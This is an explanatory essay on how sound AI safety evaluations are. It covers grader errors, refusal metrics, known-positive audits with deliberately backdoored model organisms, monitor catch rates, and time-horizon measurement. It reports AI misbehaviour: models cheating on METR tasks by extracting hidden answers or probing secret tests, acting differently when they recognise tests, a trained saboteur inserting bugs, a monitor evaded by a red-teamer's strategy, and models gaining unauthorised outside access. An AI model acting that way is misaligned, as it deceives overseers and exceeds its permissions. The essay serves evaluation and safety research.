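In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. OpenAI (2025) tested how well models resisted answering 60 forbidden questions, each asked in about 20 variations, and used an automated grader to score the responses. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI concluded that grader errors caused most of this gap.

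In one case, a landlord who despises certain groups asks what to tell them instead of the truth. Sonnet 4 refused to give advice on discrimination, and the grader correctly counted this as resistance. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit and rental history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader counted this harmless advice as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. The grader often made mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it.

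The choice of metric may have magnified the errors, because the main score covered only the tenth of attempts that the grader rated most harmful. Harmless responses wrongly rated as harmful are likely to fall in that tenth, so even a low rate of false alarms can have a large effect on the score.

OpenAI's conclusion is more credible because it favoured a competitor. But the grader errors mattered mainly for models with similar scores, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained clearly weaker than the other models despite them. Anyone repeating such a review should read the answers that passed as well as those that failed, because any harmful answer the grader missed will be among the passes.

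OpenAI noticed that the Claude models passed some tests apparently because they didn't understand the requests, which had been translated into less widely spoken languages such as Guarani. The grader correctly marked the responses harmless, but the prompts hadn't tested whether the models would refuse a request they understood. A later model that is better at Guarani might understand the request and comply. Evaluators can check a model's comprehension by asking it a harmless question of similar difficulty in the same language.

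### Refusal rates and single prompts

Anthropic published guidance on safety evaluations on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company warned that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real use.

In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan describes Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused to discuss the subject at all could score well on a refusal test, yet it would leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Anthropic wrote that in such a case "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure", so the good score would be a false negative.

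Anthropic says that a good response in biology and cybersecurity is rarely a flat refusal. The model should help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold details that would make harm easier. A grader with only the labels "refused" and "complied" has no suitable label for such a response. It may mark a careful partial answer as harmful, as OpenAI's grader did with Opus 4, or mark one that gave away too much as safe.

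Anthropic also recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Suppose two models each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests, but one refuses 5 of 100 harmless requests and the other refuses 90. There is little evidence that the second model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If its developer later trains it to refuse less often, it may start helping with harmful requests too. The harmless requests also expose technical faults, such as empty replies that the grader counts as refusals.

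Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants, recommends scoring each quality of a response separately, comparing the grader with human experts and reporting how well they agree. It also suggests grading with a different model from the one under test, and lists a model grading itself or a related model as a common fault. Yet Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's own models grading Claude's responses before release, with additional human review. A related grader may share the tested model's blind spots, so the human reviewers need to read some of the responses it cleared.

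Single-prompt tests can miss harm that develops over a conversation. People often get harmful information by escalating gradually, and Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth. Even without escalation, a model with an independent 2% chance of giving harmful help at each message has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in ten messages. A blunt, isolated request may also be easy to recognise as a test, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes behaved differently when they recognised a test.

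The main argument for simple tests is that they are cheaper and easier to repeat. Anthropic calls single-turn evaluations straightforward, since they need only a prompt, a response and a way to grade it. A developer can put the same 1,000 prompts to every version of a model and compare the results. In a longer conversation, a simulated user's next message depends on the model's last reply, so two models may face quite different tests. Longer conversations also give human labellers much more to read.

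Simple tests can also be larger. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-turn tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. If a reliable grader finds no harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.3%. If it finds none in 100 conversations, the limit is about 3%. The larger test gives a more precise estimate, but only for simple single-turn prompts.

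Replaying fixed conversations is a possible compromise. In part of the joint evaluation, OpenAI sent every model the same series of user messages, which made the test easy to repeat. But people had written those messages to find weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Another model might resist them and still have other weaknesses, and OpenAI warned against treating the results as a strict comparison.

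Simple tests cost less, which is a good reason to run them often but not to rely on them alone when deciding that a model is safe. One harmful answer to a single prompt is enough to reveal a weakness, but these tests can't show how the model behaves in longer conversations, however many prompts it answers well. A developer with a limited budget could run the simple tests on every version and save the longer conversations, which require human labelling, for versions it may release.

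## Testing the evaluation on a model known to have the danger

Every question, task and grader in a safety evaluation may work, yet the evaluation can still miss a dangerous behaviour that arises only in a situation no item covers. Similarly, a smoke alarm with a working battery, sensor and siren may not sound when a pan catches fire if it hangs in the wrong room. An evaluation also catches a dangerous model only if a prompt draws out the behaviour, a grader flags it, and a person acts on the flag. If those steps independently succeed 80%, 90% and 90% of the time, the evaluation catches only about 65% of dangerous models.

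In a known-positive test, evaluators run the evaluation on a model or response that they already know to be dangerous and see whether they detect the danger. Repeating this with many known positives estimates the sensitivity of the whole evaluation, not just of its grader. Evaluators also need to include some models known to be harmless, because an evaluation that flagged every model as dangerous would have perfect sensitivity but couldn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

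### Choosing a known positive

Evaluators can use three kinds of known positive, and each leaves something untested.

| Known positive | What it can represent | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| A model already shown to have the ability | Whether the tasks, tools and scoring register that ability | A model only just above the threshold |
| A model trained to have a hidden fault | A whole audit, from the first question to the verdict | A fault that arises by itself, or one in a more capable model |
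| A planted harmful transcript | Whether graders, monitors and reviewers notice harm in front of them | Whether the evaluation would have drawn out the harm |

For a capability test, the simplest choice is a model that has shown the ability elsewhere. A developer with a new set of hacking tasks could first run them on GPT-5.5, which succeeded in nearly all its runs on Cybench. A low score would suggest a fault in the tasks or the set-up, but a high score would be less informative, because a test that detects the ability in a very capable model may still miss it in a weaker one that is dangerous enough to need safeguards.

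Evaluations for hidden misbehaviour are harder to test, because evaluators seldom have a model they know has it. Researchers therefore train one on purpose and call it a model organism, after the animals biologists study in laboratories. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe 56 such models in *AuditBench*. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit the behaviour.

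An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each copy and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the copy to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on copies trained on documents. The tool helped much less on copies trained on conversations, and most of that gain disappeared under the stronger training against confession. Results also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. An evaluator who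 tested only one of these behaviours would have estimated the investigator's sensitivity at either 94% or 27%, depending on which they chose.

A real audit might succeed less often than this, since the investigator here knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. It might also succeed more often with a stronger investigator. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model.

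Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company tested its audit methods on models it had made to misbehave.

| Known positive | Result |
|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to be subtly misaligned | Human investigators found the problem and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to show ten different quirks | An automated audit found seven |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, trained with realistic variants of Anthropic's usual process | The audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models |
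| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it | A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and cleared two harmless models |

These results are encouraging, but they come from only a few trials. Four detections out of four are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 47%. The first trial was the only one in which Anthropic had worked hard to make the fault difficult to find. One of the three missed quirks was a tendency to quietly do poor research, which is among the risks the assessment was meant to address. All the test models were weaker than Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not fully repeated the trials on versions of its most capable models, which are the most likely to escape detection.

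A later trial produced a false negative. Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that the company trained to put bugs into code under particular conditions. The company's alignment audit missed the model, but a separate system that monitors models at work caught the harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers this consistent with its view that an audit can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. It also writes that auditing succeeded in all its earlier exercises, but one of those was the trial in which auditing missed three of ten quirks.

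Evaluators can use fewer resources by planting records of harmful conduct among ordinary ones and counting how many reach a human reviewer. Anthropic did this with five transcripts from an internal exercise. Its current monitor flags all five, but when the company injected them into a day's traffic, the second stage, which selects what a researcher will see, selected only four. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that this stage selects runs from about 38% to 96%.

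A monitor's measured catch rate also depends on where the transcripts come from. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of a set from an existing sabotage test, but only 72% of a set Anthropic generated by asking a model to play a misaligned character. A METR staff member also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring, and a second monitor caught about 0% of attempts that used the best strategy from that exercise. A high average over ready-made transcripts would not reveal such weaknesses, though Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit them.

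Real incidents can also serve as known positives once they are found. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the original search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The scan had therefore caught at most three-quarters of the incidents. Planting test cases among the 141,000 transcripts would not have exposed this fault, because the missing transcripts were not among those scanned. A known positive has to be added at the start of the process to test all of it.

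### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should reassure a developer. If *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the share of safe models that pass, then

P(danger | clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*].

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing, and 90% of safe models pass the evaluation. Among 2,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe, and 1,710 of the safe ones pass. If the evaluation has a sensitivity of 60%, 40 dangerous models also pass, so a model that passes still has a 40 in 1,750, or 2.3%, chance of being dangerous. If the sensitivity is 95%, only five dangerous models pass, and the chance falls to 5 in 1,715, or 0.3%.

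The developer sees the same clean result in both cases, but the remaining risk is almost eight times as high in the first. At a sensitivity of 10%, dangerous models would pass as often as safe ones, so a pass would leave the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%.

| Chance of danger before the test | After a clean result, 60% sensitivity | After a clean result, 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
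| 5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 16% | 2.3% |

A low prior probability of danger can make up for a weak test. A model with a 1% prior that passes the weaker test is less likely to be dangerous than one with a 30% prior that passes the stronger test. But most of the reassurance then comes from the prior, which needs its own evidence.

Doubt about the test's sensitivity also raises the remaining risk. If a developer thinks sensitivities of 60% and 95% are equally likely, the average chance of missing a dangerous model is 22.5%. If the model had a 5% chance of being dangerous before the test, a clean result leaves a 1.3% chance, about four times the figure for a test known to have 95% sensitivity.

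### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied on both a low prior probability of dangerous goals and a sensitive assessment. It argued that the prior was low because people had used earlier Claude models widely without seeing signs of such goals, and because Opus 4.6 closely resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic also considered its training tasks too narrow to reward power-seeking. When it had tried to create misaligned models, small changes to its normal training had not readily produced one with consistent or well-hidden bad goals.

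The assessment found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals that were consistent across situations. Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, citing the trials on deliberately misaligned models, the model's frequent small errors, and a test in which it had to complete a secret side task unnoticed. Opus 4.6 succeeded only 18% of the time, so Anthropic expected to catch a model that applied the same skill to a real hidden goal. It was less confident about catching misbehaviour confined to rare situations. It judged the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions to be "very low but not negligible".

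METR agreed with that overall judgement in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR accepted three of Anthropic's four main claims, including the low prior, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

METR's two main reasons were that it expected models to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and that it knew of minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed. Its examples of misaligned conduct include 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's time-horizon tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. When a fault that an assessment missed turns up elsewhere, it works like an accidental known positive. METR rated the missed behaviours as low in severity but thought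 similar ones might remain undetected.

Anthropic told METR privately that the secret side-task experiment also had methodological faults and that the model's real success rate was probably lower. This made the result slightly less worrying, but it also made METR more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in the other experiments.

METR was more confident in its conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This evidence comes from real use rather than a staged test, but it is only available after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it. Anthropic also acknowledges that a sufficiently cautious misaligned model could, in principle, go unnoticed for months, though it considers this very unlikely.

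The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Still, METR has been more critical of Anthropic's reasoning elsewhere. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic argument about the risk of models automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR also recommended keeping some assessment methods out of model development, so that a good result reflects generally good behavior rather than fixes aimed at the test. The same precaution makes sense for known positives. If auditors adjust their methods until they find a familiar set of planted faults, their detection rate will overstate their chances of finding a new fault.

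### When a model recognises the test

A scenario that a model can recognise as a test is a defective item, because the model may behave differently in real use. Suppose an evaluation would catch 80% of dangerous models if none of them recognised it as a test, but half of them do and behave well. Its sensitivity drops to 40%. With the 5% prior used above, a model that passes then has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, instead of 1.2%. Adding more scenarios that are just as easy to recognise would not help.

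Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. The simulation imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They measured recognition of the test by recording how often each model mentioned that it might be in one.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
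|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These rates don't show how often a model changes its behaviour. Models often mentioned that they might be in a test, then later acted as if the situation were real. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

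They therefore asked the Claude models directly to tell the tests from real use. In one version, a model saw one transcript from the institute's real use of Claude Code and one from the simulation, and had to pick out the simulated one. When both involved ordinary coding tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right only 62% of the time. When the simulated transcript included an opportunity for sabotage, accuracy was high. The early Opus 4.5 was also slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at some of these comparisons, even though it mentioned tests less than half as often, so a low rate of mentions is poor evidence that a scenario is convincing.

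Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. One is the environment, for example an implausible reply from a simulated tool, which evaluators can fix. Their more realistic simulation helped, as Sonnet 4.5 judged the original version of the testing software more test-like than the new one 74% of the time. The other is the task itself, such as helping to change the values of the model's own successor. If models do such work in real use, they will be just as suspicious there, and the test will still represent their behaviour. If they don't yet do it, a more realistic environment may not remove the suspicion.

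Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people who read a sample of them judged every one to be a false alarm. The researchers relied on human review because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on. Transcripts with planted sabotage could have supplied such cases. Two of the models also refused many of the research tasks, which left them little opportunity to sabotage those tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be noticed.

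Another approach is to weaken the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. In its tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with being tested and repeated its automated audits. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic regards this as some evidence against misbehaviour that appears only when a situation seems real, but concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such misbehaviour. The method could be checked on a model trained to behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

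According to Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report that a model's ability to recognise tests only partly undermines alignment assessments. The company rated the risk from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because of its uncertainty. Zvi objects that recognition would undermine an assessment far more if the model were dangerous. Bayes' rule supports his objection, because sensitivity depends only on how dangerous models behave in the test. A harmless model has little reason to act differently when it recognises a test, so measurements on harmless models can't show how much a dangerous one would change its behaviour.

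## Working out how far the defects move the score

Once evaluators know which items and graders are faulty, they can estimate what the score would have been without the faults. The estimate is usually a range, because the model was not tested on sound versions of the faulty items. A developer can then see whether all or only part of the range lies below the threshold.

### Impossible tasks

Suppose a share *b* of a benchmark's tasks is impossible, and a model solves a share *p* of the rest. Then

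observed score = (1 − *b*)*p*,

and dividing the observed score by 1 − *b* gives *p*. In the earlier example of 50 hacking tasks, six were impossible, so *b* is 12%. The model's 48% divided by 0.88 is 54.5%, the same as 24 of 44.

This correction assumes that the model would have solved the six tasks, once repaired, as often as the others. It might have done worse, because complicated tasks have more parts that can break and may also be harder. Scoring all six as failures and then all six as successes gives the lowest and highest possible scores.

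| The six impossible tasks | Score | 95% interval | Assumption about the repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 24 of 50, or 48% | 35% to 61% | The model would fail them all |
| Excluded | 24 of 44, or 54.5% | 40% to 68% | The model would do as well as on the others |
| Counted as successes | 30 of 50, or 60% | 46% to 72% | The model would solve them all |

The intervals show sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which tasks the developer chose. All three include the 50% threshold, so 50 tasks are too few to establish which side of it the model's score falls on, even after a perfect audit. The developer would need about 460 sound tasks to distinguish a score of 54.5% from one of 50%.

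Adding tasks reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the effect of defects. If the benchmark had 5,000 tasks and 12% of them were impossible, the margin of error would be only about 1.4 percentage points, but the score would still be about 6.5 points too low.

Before starting an audit, an evaluator can work out how many impossible tasks would change the verdict. If the observed score is *S*, the threshold is *T*, and *b* is the share of tasks that are impossible, the corrected score reaches the threshold when *b* = 1 − *S*/*T*. With a threshold of 50%, a model that scores 48% would reach it if 4% of the tasks were impossible, or two out of 50. At a score of 30%, 20 of the 50 tasks (40%) would have to be impossible, so a quick audit may be enough.

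On a large benchmark, evaluators may have to estimate *b* from a sample. If they check 100 random tasks and find 12 impossible ones, the 95% interval for *b* is 7% to 20%. For an observed score of 48%, that puts the corrected score between 52% and 60%.

The formula fails if models can pass some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI's engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, and the best model passed 80.3% of the whole benchmark. Dividing 80.3% by 0.659 gives 122%, which is impossible. The general formula is

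observed score = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bg*,

where *g* is the share of faulty tasks that the model passes. The model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 faulty tasks, and it could have passed all of them. Its score on the 482 sound tasks could therefore be anything from 70% to 100%. An evaluator with a list of the faulty tasks could simply recount, but OpenAI published only the totals.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

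A grader's flags come from two sources: harmful responses that it catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Let *r* be the true share of harmful responses, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *c* its specificity (the share of harmless responses that it correctly clears). Then

observed rate = *sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 5% of its responses to a set of harmful requests are harmful. The true rate is 6%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%. Of 10,000 responses, 600 are harmful and 9,400 are harmless. The grader flags 420 of the harmful responses and 47 of the harmless ones. The observed rate is 467 in 10,000, or 4.67%, so the model passes when it should fail.

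Solving the equation for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (observed rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

In this example, that is 0.0417 / 0.695, or 6%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for tests that sometimes misclassify people, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders.

A grader with low specificity can make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the specificity in the example were 95%, the grader would wrongly flag 470 harmless responses, and the observed rate would be 8.9%. As Lee and colleagues show, the two kinds of error balance when the true rate is

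(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)].

A grader that misses 30% of harmful responses overstates harm when the true rate of harmful responses is below a balance point, and understates it when the rate is above that point. The balance point is 1.6% for a specificity of 99.5% and 14.3% for a specificity of 95%. The same grader can therefore make a fairly safe model look more dangerous than it is and a worse model look safer than it is. At the balance point, the missed responses are offset by harmless ones wrongly marked as harmful, so the overall rate is right even though the grader still misses 30% of the harmful responses.

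### How uncertain the correction is

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If *o* is the observed rate among *n* graded responses, and people have labelled *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

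The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this figure on either side. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited sample size. In 10,000 simulated trials at each of 21 true rates, their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few of those rates.

Suppose people labelled 100 harmful and 200 harmless responses to measure the accuracy of the grader in the example. With the adjustments, the corrected rate has an interval of 3.3% to 7.5%, so the developer can't tell whether the model is above or below the 5% limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from a single false alarm in 200 responses. If people labelled 1,000 harmless responses and found five false alarms, the interval would narrow to between 4.8% and 7.2%. Harmless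 responses are usually easy to find, so this may be an easy improvement to make.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when *s* + *c* − 1 is small, as it is for a poor grader. In the example this number is 0.695, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.4 points in the corrected rate. For a grader with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 60%, the same error would become 6.7 points. If *s* + *c* equals 1, the grader flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

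The correction also assumes that the grader errs at the same rates in the test as it did on the labelled responses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar, states this limitation. It measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on 164 pairs, then applied the correction to 65,704. A safety grader's error rates can vary too much between subjects for the assumption to hold. FAR.AI's grader missed 33% of harmful responses in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. If the grader in the example caught only 55% of the harmful responses in the subject being tested, an observed rate of 4.67% would mean a true rate of 7.7%. Evaluators should therefore correct each subject separately if they have enough labels.

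How evaluators choose the responses to label matters too. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if harmful responses are more common in the labelled set than in the test, so evaluators can add harmful examples. But if they select the sample by the grader's verdict, as FAR.AI did, they can't take the sensitivity directly from it.

With such a sample, evaluators can estimate how many of the test's flagged responses and how many of its cleared responses are harmful, then add the two. In the example, the grader flagged 4.67% of the responses, and 90% of those are harmful, which contributes 4.2 percentage points. If people read 200 of the cleared responses and find four harmful ones, the cleared group contributes another 1.9 points, for a total of 6.1%. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and sampling error among the cleared responses alone gives a range of 4.9% to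 9.0% for the total.

An evaluator could also skip the grader and estimate the rate from people's labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same number of labels and an unlimited supply of graded responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the grader cannot give a more precise estimate at any true rate unless both exceed about 85%. At a true rate of 6%, both must reach about 95% under their formula. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven AI graders they tested was accurate enough. The grader in the example would still help, despite its low sensitivity, because it rarely flags a harmless response.

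### When a model never succeeds

A score of zero doesn't show that a model's chance of success is zero. If the model succeeds in each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. With no successes in 60 trials, the bound is about 5%. If 12 of those trials were invalid, only 48 count, and the bound rises to about 6%.

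A scorer that misses successes raises the bound further. If it recognises only 70% of them, the evaluator has to divide the bound by 0.7, which raises it from 6.1% to 8.6%. In the example from Gekker and colleagues, a model counted as dangerous if it could carry out an attack in 10% of attempts. Two ordinary defects have therefore removed most of the wide margin that sixty failures seemed to leave below that threshold.

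Trials that share a task aren't fully independent. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If 60 failures came from six runs on each of ten tasks, and every task always gave the same result, they would count as only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26%.

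### METR's check of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Defects affect a time horizon less predictably than a percentage score. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt 170 tasks and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. It then fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. METR's estimates were 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 30 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.8. On that curve, the model solves roughly 91% of 10-minute tasks and 16% of 20-hour tasks. A spurious failure on a 10-minute task therefore lowers the horizon much more than one on a 20-hour task, which the model would probably have failed anyway.

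Removing the seven problematic tasks METR had found raised the 50% horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. This 46-minute increase is small compared with the original 95% interval, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also found that removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, about 28%. The defects had lowered both scores without hiding an unusual jump between the two models, one of the main things METR was looking for.

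METR also checked whether its tasks could measure a much stronger model. It combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task into a "composite" agent and calculated that agent's horizon. The horizon was about 10 hours with all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic ones. Removing the tasks had a larger effect here, probably because the composite agent failed so few tasks that faulty ones made up a larger share of its failures.

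METR calls the composite figure "significantly biased upward" because it uses the luckiest agent's result on each task, chosen after the results were known. If ten agents each had an independent 10% chance of solving a task, the composite would count it as solved 65% of the time. Some of the successes may also have involved cheating. The figure is useful as a rough limit on what the tasks can measure, but no actual agent had that ability.

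Cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a larger effect than the seven tasks. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. METR counted these 14 as failures.

| Treatment | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
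| Cheating counts as success, seven tasks removed | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR considered even the last estimate, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours, "far from concerning", and its risk conclusion did not change. Its forecast leaves less room for error, however. METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and judged that 20 hours would still be too short for the threats it was considering. Raising the projection by 28% gives about 17 hours, but raising it in proportion to the 5-hour-15-minute estimate gives about 26 hours, above the 20-hour limit. This scaling is crude because the same changes would alter the past results behind the projection. METR was also confident because agents usually do worse in real work than on its tasks.

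The choice of curve also affects the estimate. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its fitting method had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, not much less than the seven tasks had added. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Within that range, a small change in measured ability can produce a large change in the horizon, so the same few defects may matter more for a weaker model.

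### Checking successes as well as failures

METR warned that its correction was biased because it had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs. Reviewing only failures misses some false passes, and it can also make an accurate score wrong.

Suppose a test has 80 sound tasks, of which a model solves 40, and 20 ambiguous ones, on which it guesses the intended meaning half the time. It passes 50 of the 100 tasks, which matches its true score of 50% on the sound ones. A reviewer who reads only the failures finds ten ambiguous tasks and removes them, but the ten that the model passed by luck remain, so the score rises to 50 out of 90, or 55.6%. Removing all 20 ambiguous tasks would leave 40 out of 80, the correct 50%.

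METR's search for cheating included successful runs, but a monitor designed to detect cheating may miss a task whose tests check too little. A blind check could find both kinds of fault. One reviewer would judge a random sample of tasks from their instructions, environments and scoring rules, without seeing any model's results. Another would read a random mix of successful and failed runs, with the verdicts and models' names removed, and decide whether each agent had completed the task. The evaluators should write down their criteria for excluding tasks before they start, and exclude a faulty task for every model, including those that passed it.

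A reviewer doesn't need to check many successes. If they read 60 randomly chosen successes and find no false passes, the zero-success bound implies that fewer than about 5% of all the successes are false. A few false passes can still matter when a score is close to the threshold. In the 50-task example, suppose three of the model's 24 successes came from reading the answer in a leftover log file. Excluding those three tasks as well as the six impossible ones leaves 21 of 41, or 51.2%. Counting the three as failures gives 21 of 44, or 47.7%, so the verdict depends on how the developer treats the cheating.

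### How much the treatment of cheating can matter

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, is an extreme case. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

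| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Removing seven faulty tasks had changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by a factor of only 1.28.

One likely reason the range is so wide is a shortage of long tasks. In its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had very few tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours. After METR discarded the runs in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so a few remaining results determined the curve. METR already considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

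When a model cheats, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't, which can produce a false negative, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the run avoids both assumptions, but it skews the score unless the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will make it look too capable.

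METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Relying on other evidence is reasonable when a test fails, but the low figure of 11.3 hours adds little support to METR's conclusion. Reporting only that figure would make the result look far more settled than it was.

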